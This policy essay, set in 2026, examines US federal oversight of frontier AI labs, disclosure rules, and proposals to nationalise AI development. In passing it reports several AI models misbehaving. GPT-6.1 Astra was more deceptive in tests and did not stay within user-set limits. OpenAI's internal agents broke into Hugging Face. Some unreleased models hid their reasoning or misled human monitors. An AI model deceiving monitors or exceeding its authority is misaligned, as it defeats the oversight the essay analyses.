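Earlier promises of this kind depended partly on who was president. After Trump's election in November 2024, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made under President Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The pledges had some value, since several companies had reported progress on testing and security, though they might have done that work anyway.

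### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and the Treasury's Scott Bessent as members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks will advise from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

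Clayton has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

The Force has no known power of its own to block a model. Its members bring the powers of their own agencies, such as the Treasury's control of sanctions. But Riley's list of members does not include Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department issued the June directive. The Force could still have great influence if it decides when Commerce should act. Nothing published so far gives a test for that decision.

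The Force's instructions could support either blocking a release or approving it. Trump said the Force would make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The charter tells members to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its leading firms, has shaped the rules to suit itself. Hegseth and Michael also run a department that wants to use the best models as soon as it can.

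### Why the administration rejects a slowdown

In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

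Clayton rejected the idea on CNBC, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." Riley reports that he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump gave a similar reason, "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also said on the day of the Accord that the country should not "stifle" the technology.

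If the first country to build much more powerful AI gains a lasting military advantage, slowing American AI development while China continues could be a serious mistake. The Chinese government has shown little interest in slowing down too. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline doesn't limit AI training.

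Amodei accepts much of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He disagrees with Clayton about how much time America can spare. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a six-week delay by every American lab would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead. Clayton may think the lead is smaller, or that any loss is too much, but he gives no figure in his published remarks.

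An official who rejects a slowdown could still block a single model that has failed its tests. Clayton has said nothing publicly that rules out a block, and the same administration imposed one in June. The worry is that the most dangerous model will often also be the most capable, and that an official who sees falling behind as the main risk will find reasons to approve it.

### What the labs held back

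OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits users set and on telling them what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

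The government might well have passed GPT-6.1 Astra. The June order's benchmark covers only hacking ability, whereas Jain complained about obedience and honesty. A model can be no better at hacking than the last one and still be more likely to hack something without being asked. CAISI could look for such behaviour under its own agreement with OpenAI, but the public doesn't know whether it did. Even if its officials are willing to block a dangerous model, an executive may fail to do so because its test measures a different danger.

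Anthropic's delay concerned a model that did not exist yet. On 30 November Amodei said the company had moved pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably, and it was moving more than 100 extra employees to this work. He also promised a longer delay if the company was not happy with its progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another while testing continued.

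Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier. Outsiders cannot check whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Still, both labs publicly gave up time they could have used to compete, and both described the decision as their own.

### Caution or market position?

These delays could mean that the labs, which see their models' faults first, have become more cautious than the executive. David Sacks offers a less flattering explanation. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators, according to UA.News. On this view, strict rules help a rich company that can afford to comply, and a shared slowdown keeps the leading labs ahead. As an investor, Sacks has his own interest in light regulation. He was among those who pushed back against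 the May draft that Trump declined to sign, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The industry's record partly supports him. Some industry officials wanted to cut that draft's 90-day review to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with a general wish for caution. Anthropic has relaxed its own rules before. In 2023 it promised to define its next tier of safeguards before releasing a model that needed the current tier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus without fully doing so. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

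Anthropic's specific requests fit the charge less well. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Such rules would do little to keep start-ups out, though they could still burden a company about to catch up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise how the bill treated state laws, so Anthropic's private requests may have differed from its chief executive's essay.

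The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. According to UA.News, he thinks real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI rules is public. By that standard, the executive's review framework looks worse than Anthropic's proposals, because leading labs commented on a draft in private and smaller competitors still can't read the final version.

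Amodei could also sincerely fear his technology and profit from rules that reflect that fear, so proving that he benefits commercially won't establish his motives. The timing of the November delay doesn't establish them either, because he announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them or put buyers off.

A lab's restraint would be better evidence if the lab lost ground to rivals because of it. Sacks's explanation would look weak if Anthropic published its safety targets, missed them in January and kept waiting while OpenAI released a stronger model. It would look much stronger if Anthropic dropped the delay as soon as a rival pulled ahead, or if its lobbyists privately sought the protection from state laws and lawsuits that Amodei rejects in public. Outside evaluators could help by confirming that GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests and that Anthropic could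 have begun training in November, although thezvi complains that the labs have not given them all the access they promised.

June was a weak test of the executive's caution. The administration was already fighting the company behind Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days. A stronger test would be a model that a lab in good standing wants to sell, but in which government testers have found flaws, while a Chinese competitor is close behind. Officials may already have faced such a choice under the August framework, but they publish neither the test results nor their decisions.

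## Could a developer keep a system from the government?

Officials can block a model only if they know about it. In 2026 they usually did, because the leading labs showed them new models before the public saw them. A developer that wanted to keep a system from the government could do any of these things:

- Release it to nobody. The government can't use the model, but neither can any other customer.
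- Refuse to supply the government. Other customers get the model, or get it on terms that the government doesn't.
- Conceal it. The developer doesn't tell officials that the model exists.

A developer can withhold a model from release, refuse the government certain uses of it, or conceal that it exists, and can do any one of these without the others. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone and said so publicly. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes while it briefed other agencies about a more powerful model. No leading lab is known to have concealed a finished model from the whole government, although successful concealment would leave no public evidence.

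### What developers have to disclose

No American law requires a company to release a product. Companies can also normally refuse to sell to the government, though the Defense Production Act is the main exception. Most of the legal limits on concealing a system come from US states and Europe.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

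- They publish a yearly framework on how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using models inside the company, though they can redact trade secrets and security details, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
- When they deploy a new frontier model, they publish its intended uses, the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.
- They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that these summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

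SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic later used the same thresholds in its draft bill.

A company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish the deployment report, which is required only when someone outside the company gets the model. California would have to learn about the model from the developer's summaries of the risks from internal use, which might not reveal much. The developer bases these on its own assessment and doesn't have to give the state access to the model. Staff could also use a new model for weeks before the next summary is due. Outsiders can't check the summaries because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

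New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it requires disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California has developers publish their deployment reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the notice can fall due before training ends. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that never meant to offer a model there could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

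There is no federal equivalent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said in April that "the federal government requires zero transparency," and Congress has passed no general reporting duty since. The president could use the Defense Production Act to demand information from a lab. Even without such a demand, it is a crime to lie to federal officials about something that matters to their work, so a developer can often legally stay silent about a model but can't safely deny that it exists.

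### The reporting rule of 2023

For a little over a year, the federal government did have a rule aimed at concealment. President Biden's order of October 2023, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could evade human control. Biden used the Defense Production Act as his legal basis. Companies had to report:

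- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in safety tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. These reports could have helped officials notice a developer that had the computers for a frontier model but hadn't reported one.

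The reporting duty began when a company planned to train a model, whether or not it released the model, but it gave officials no power to stop the training. The computing threshold was a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Republican critics argued that a law about defence production did not cover reports on commercial software.

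In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order doesn't require developers to tell the government about unfinished models.

### Apple and the FBI

The best-known American precedent for refusing to help the government is Apple's refusal to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a phone that one of the attackers had used. It may have been set to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let the FBI try passcodes quickly.

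Apple had already given investigators the phone backups it held on its own servers, but it refused to write the new software. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in a public letter that the software could unlock other phones, and that nobody could guarantee who would end up using it. Apple told the court that writing it would take six to ten engineers up to a month, so it objected mainly to what the software would do rather than to the work. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay. A week later it said it had opened the phone with outside help, and dropped the case.

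No court decided whether Apple was right in San Bernardino. The dispute still supports a lab that refuses to retrain a model without its safeguards more than a lab that refuses to hand over a finished model, because Apple did give the data it already had to the FBI.

Apple's refusal also worked only until the FBI found somebody else to unlock the phone. A lab with close rivals has the same problem, as Anthropic discovered when OpenAI took the Pentagon's business. And Cook refused openly, with a judge ready to hear both sides, so his example doesn't support a company that wants to hide a system.

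### Who got Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab withholding a model from the public, but Anthropic did not keep it from the government as a whole. Anthropic says it first used an early version internally on 24 February 2026. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use the same day, though it isn't known whether Hegseth had heard of the model.

The public learned about it by accident a month later. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left material about the model in an unsecured data store, including a draft blog post warning of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

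Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to the Project Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that a company official said Anthropic had briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and others, but wouldn't say whether it had told the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the briefings took place before the announcement. None of these accounts gives a date for the first briefing, so officials may have known from the start or heard only after the leak. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks by the time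 of the announcement.

Being briefed about a model is different from being able to use it. Axios and other outlets gradually established who had access that April:

| Public body | Reported position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing the model |
| National Security Agency | Using it |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Wider use, according to a single source |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access |
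| CISA | Briefed, but without access on 21 April |
| UK AISI | Had access, which it shared with British intelligence |

The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a security risk. Meanwhile CISA, which helps defend American power plants and banks, lacked access to a model that British officials could use. The reason is unclear. Anthropic may not have offered access, or CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, may have had too few people to arrange it. Reuters later reported that CISA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*, which relied on unnamed insiders.

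A developer can cooperate with some agencies and not others, and in April Anthropic had a large say in which ones. Several agencies badly wanted the model. "All the intel agencies use Anthropic," an administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), adding that every department except the Pentagon wanted to. That demand gave the company some protection in its dispute with Hegseth, much more than it would have had if it had hidden the model.

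### Models that never leave the company

By August Anthropic had a model stronger than Mythos 5. Its risk report that month described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it often trains exploratory models it never intends to sell. Model 2 was a smaller step than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

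Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. Under the version of its safety policy that took effect in February, the company's risk reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Internal use of a model can be risky even if no customer ever uses it. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was running internally. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour safety review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. A day of testing was too short to reproduce the long tasks that led to this behaviour.

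Outside reviewers have also found the companies' evidence thin. The research group METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion about its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees probably knew the model well, but 16 people who work for the developer are a narrow basis for a judgement that affects everyone else.

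On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

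The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to win an argument inside their company. But neither company disputed the main claims in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under consideration that would give customers limited access through business and scientific products.

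Rules that begin at release have a serious weakness. The more dangerous a developer thinks a model is, the more likely it is to keep the model inside the company, where those rules don't apply. The June order has this weakness because its 30-day review starts only if the developer plans to give the model to outside partners. Biden's rule, which no longer exists, would have applied to such a model during planning.

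### Why secrets get out

A developer would have trouble keeping a frontier model secret for long. Hundreds of employees may work on it, and some will object to how the company handles it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a public warning that AI could end humanity, and his post drew more than 115 million views within days. He told Axios that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so money evidently didn't keep him there. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, which makes it somewhat safer for people like him to speak.

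Labs also depend on other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview on their cloud platforms, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak in Fable 5. Suppliers of computing power can see how much a lab uses, even if they can't see what it is training.

A company with public shareholders can be sued if it misleads them about something important. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Securities law doesn't require a lab to list its unreleased models, but a hidden model that drove the lab's research or caused a break-in would be hard to leave out of its disclosures for long.

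Finally, foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to spy on the labs. American agencies monitor those services, so they could learn about an American company's model by intercepting foreign messages, though by then the foreign service might have the model's weights.

Even if a developer keeps a system secret, the secret won't last long if rivals can build the same thing. According to The Decoder, the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that OpenAI did much good by withholding the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, because others could replicate the work so easily. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. UK AISI's tests suggest that OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills that same spring.

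### When is withholding justified?

Keeping a dangerous model from everyone can leave people exposed to attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. If Anthropic had kept the model's findings to itself, the flaw would have stayed open until someone else found it, possibly an attacker using a rival's model. A limited release gave defenders a head start. Total withholding makes more sense for a model that even careful users can't control. But it makes little sense if the developer's own staff keep using that model every day, because the company keeps the benefits while outsiders still bear some of the risk.

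Refusing to supply the government is easier to defend. Officials might use a model to spy on citizens or entrench a leader, and might seize full control of it once they depend on it. They might also fail to keep it secure. In 2017 thieves published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that Microsoft said they had stolen from the NSA. Within a month other attackers had built it into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted about a third of England's health trusts. A lab could reasonably worry that giving a model's weights to several agencies would create more places to steal them from.

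A developer can act on all these worries openly. Others can respond to a refusal only if they know about it. If Anthropic publicly refuses to supply a model for mass surveillance, Congress can change the law, a court can hear the case, and the Pentagon can hire a competitor.

If a lab hides a model from the government, officials can't warn the lab about a spy trying to steal it or tell hospitals to prepare for the attacks it makes possible. Nobody outside the company can check its belief that the model is under control. OpenAI's staff held that belief wrongly for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A hidden model also gives its owners an advantage that voters and regulators don't know to question. Davidson and his co-authors fear that such exclusive access could help a small group take power.

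The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure could cause the harm. Once officials know that a model exists, they can demand it, and a company that refuses may face a blacklist or a compulsory order. The philosopher John Rawls drew a relevant distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between conscientious refusal, in which the authorities know that someone is disobeying, and conscientious evasion, in which the person hides it. His example of evasion was secretly breaking the laws that required Americans to return people who had escaped from slavery. Hiding these people was plainly right, and announcing it would have led to their return.

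The comparison with people who hid fugitives helps the developer less than it seems to. Those people took a risk themselves to protect somebody else, whereas a lab that hides a powerful model keeps something valuable for itself, and strangers bear much of the risk if thieves take the model or the company loses control of it. A lab can also tell officials what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and how the company guards the weights without handing them over.

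### Would distrust of one administration be enough?

Suppose a lab's leaders sincerely believe that the current president would misuse their new model. The August ruling on retaliation against Anthropic gives them some grounds for worry. Their belief might justify refusing to hand over the weights. But the president doesn't control Congress, the courts, California's emergency office or foreign regulators, so it doesn't justify hiding the model from all of them.

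A lab could, for example, brief the senior members of both parties on the congressional intelligence committees. It already has to send California a summary of its internal risks. But the White House would probably find out, because California may pass reports of serious safety incidents to the federal government, and members of Congress may leak the news. A president who learned about the model this way might be angrier than one whom the company had told directly. But Congress would also know about the model and could question any attempt to seize it. The company could also go to court, as Anthropic did with mixed results. If the company had told no one and the secret came out, it would face the same president with fewer allies.

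The developer is also a poor judge of whether the government deserves to know. Secrecy protects its lead and its freedom to act, so the developer has a strong incentive to think badly of whoever might interfere. Almost any president will face some lab that distrusts them. If Anthropic's leaders could hide a model from Trump because they distrusted him, Elon Musk could hide one from a Democratic successor for the same reason, and the public would have to trust both of them with systems it didn't know existed.

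The developer would have a much stronger case for secrecy if the president were defying court orders and wanted to use the model to stay in office illegally. Even then, it would have good reason to tell legislators and judges who opposed him about the model, since they would need to know what he was trying to get.

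## Should the government take over frontier AI development?

If the government built the most capable models itself, no private developer could hide one from it. Officials would choose what to train as well as what to release, so a takeover would extend the executive's final say to every decision about a model.

### What a takeover could look like

The government could buy or seize a lab and own its model weights and computers. The Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the shareholders, and investors valued OpenAI alone at about $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

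Alternatively, the government could lead a single national project and hire the existing labs to do the work. Officials would set the goals, provide the money and decide who had access, much as the Pentagon does when a company builds it a fighter jet. The labs' owners would keep their companies but lose much of the control over what their best researchers worked on.

Officials can also gain control gradually. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". This uses "nationalisation" loosely, since most weapons manufacturers would also count as partly nationalised. But small steps can add up to real control. Officials could use a military contract to decide which version of a model a lab builds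 first, and security rules to decide which researchers may see the weights. They could vote on the next training run if they had a seat on the board.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*. He is writing about superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than people. He says his main claim is a forecast that the US government will end up in charge, but he also argues that it should:

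1. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough to win, and the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
2. Something that powerful needs a tested chain of command. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders more than a chief executive. He says the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.
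3. A private company can't protect its weights from Chinese spies. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, with help from the intelligence agencies. He thinks this reason is almost enough by itself.
4. Somebody may have to slow down at a critical moment to make the systems safe. Competing labs would struggle to agree on this, and ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week.
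5. Only a government can defend the country against hostile AI systems and get other states to accept limits on theirs.

Most of the case for a takeover depends on AI becoming a weapon that decides wars. If it remains a useful and sometimes dangerous tool, security rules and safety laws may be enough. The security argument also supports government protection more clearly than government management, since officials could guard a private data centre without choosing what the company trains there. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, but even if that is true, it doesn't show which arrangement would keep the spies out.

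The chain of command is also less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. He compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons, but the American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. But he also writes that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration", which is hard to accept after reading Judge Lin's ruling on Anthropic.

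### How the forecast has held up

Aschenbrenner gave rough dates, so it is possible to compare his forecast with events up to early December 2026.

| What he expected | When | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself | Before the state takes over | Largely right: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AI | Around 2026 or 2027 | Officials used the phrase earlier than he expected, but have not started such a project |
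| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | By late 2026 to 2028 | They remain competitors |
| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | As the project begins | Private investors still pay for most of it |
| A few hundred top researchers move to a secure site | By late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of it |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons. Neither statement led the government to take over the labs' work.

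Officials have instead tried to supervise the companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force said in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He wanted labs to repair the harm they cause, without "holding people back" from developing the technology. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in December the White House was still dealing with separate companies under the voluntary Accord.

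Aschenbrenner was right that officials would become much more involved, but so far they have controlled who gets models rather than building them. His forecast runs to 2028, and he expected the government to be slow. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, yet the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Altman has also said that it might be better if AGI "were a government project", though he considered this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person.

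### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought, which also published the paper on AI-enabled coups, warns readers not to be confident that centralising AGI development would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note.

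Merging the American labs would reduce the pressure on each to release a model before the others. But teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Competition also has safety benefits, because labs examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the labs pooled their computing power, America might get further ahead and then have time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a large government project might be slow and less inventive. It would also be politically difficult to pause a project that Congress had funded to beat China. This is a serious worry, since Clayton has already rejected a slowdown.

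A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect against theft and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps sooner. If the project grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate labs did. Forethought thinks the government could protect several labs, or make them meet strict standards, though Forethought admits this is outside its expertise.

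A government-run AI project could still leak its secrets, as the Manhattan Project did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Wartime secrecy and military guards didn't prevent the leak, though private companies might well have done worse.

Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project with no American competitor could keep its best systems for a small group, whereas competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers. Few people outside the project would know enough to expose misconduct or detect a secret loyalty in a model. The project would also be closer to the White House than any one of several labs would be, because the president's attention is limited.

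Congress could write safeguards into the project's charter, but officials could later remove or ignore them. Competition between labs is harder to abolish because it comes from companies that want to survive. This seems to be the strongest part of Forethought's case, although competition gives little protection if one lab gets far ahead.

Forethought also doubts that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will probably leave fewer developers, but if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two companies could each cover their costs. A government can also work closely with several companies through defence contracts. The best reason to reject Forethought's guess would be evidence that only a merged project could secure its weights, or that Congress would never manage to restrain competing labs.

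### From the army to a civilian commission

The army ran the Manhattan Project but relied heavily on contractors. The University of California operated Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Aschenbrenner says that Congress didn't know about the project, but officials told a few of its leaders in 1944. Harry Truman learned the important details only after he became president.

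After the war, the War Department supported a bill that would have let military officers run the new atomic agency. Many of the scientists campaigned against it, and Congress chose civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the army's laboratories, factories, nuclear material and weapons work. The president chose the five civilians who led it, and the Senate confirmed them.

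Civilian control stayed within the executive branch. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year, and he could order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces. A military committee advised on weapons and could take its objections to the service secretaries. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors) and created the "restricted data" secrecy rules.

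Congress gave itself a much stronger role than it had during the war. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the commission had to keep them "fully and currently informed". Congress also controlled the budget and could rewrite the law, as it did in 1954 to let private companies own reactors under licence.

The commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it was too lenient with the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. A state AI project that judged whether its own models were safe would have the same conflict.

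The Manhattan Project is a weak precedent for taking over AI development. In 1942 America had no atomic bomb industry to take over, so the government didn't have to buy out shareholders or cut off customers. The project's spending peaked at 0.4% of national output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a private data-centre venture involving OpenAI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Private investors can already pay for AI on that scale, so a lack of money is a weak reason for a takeover.

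Nuclear power also reached private companies years after the bomb, whereas businesses and hospitals already use the same general-purpose models that interest the military. A government that took over the labs would have to keep serving these customers or close much of a civilian industry. It would also have to combine labs that use different methods and could not easily stop researchers from quitting.

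The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* adds that officials can fence off uranium, but not code and knowledge that have already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good argument against nationalising AI as a whole. It is weaker against nationalising a single unreleased model, whose weights may exist in only a few guarded data centres.

### Shares in the labs

Few people have proposed that the government own the whole AI industry. Ackerman (2026) did so in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but American politicians have mostly discussed taking shares in the companies.

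The Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies by late November, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No frontier lab is known to be among them. The administration made these investments without congressional approval, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that many deals rest on untested legal authority.

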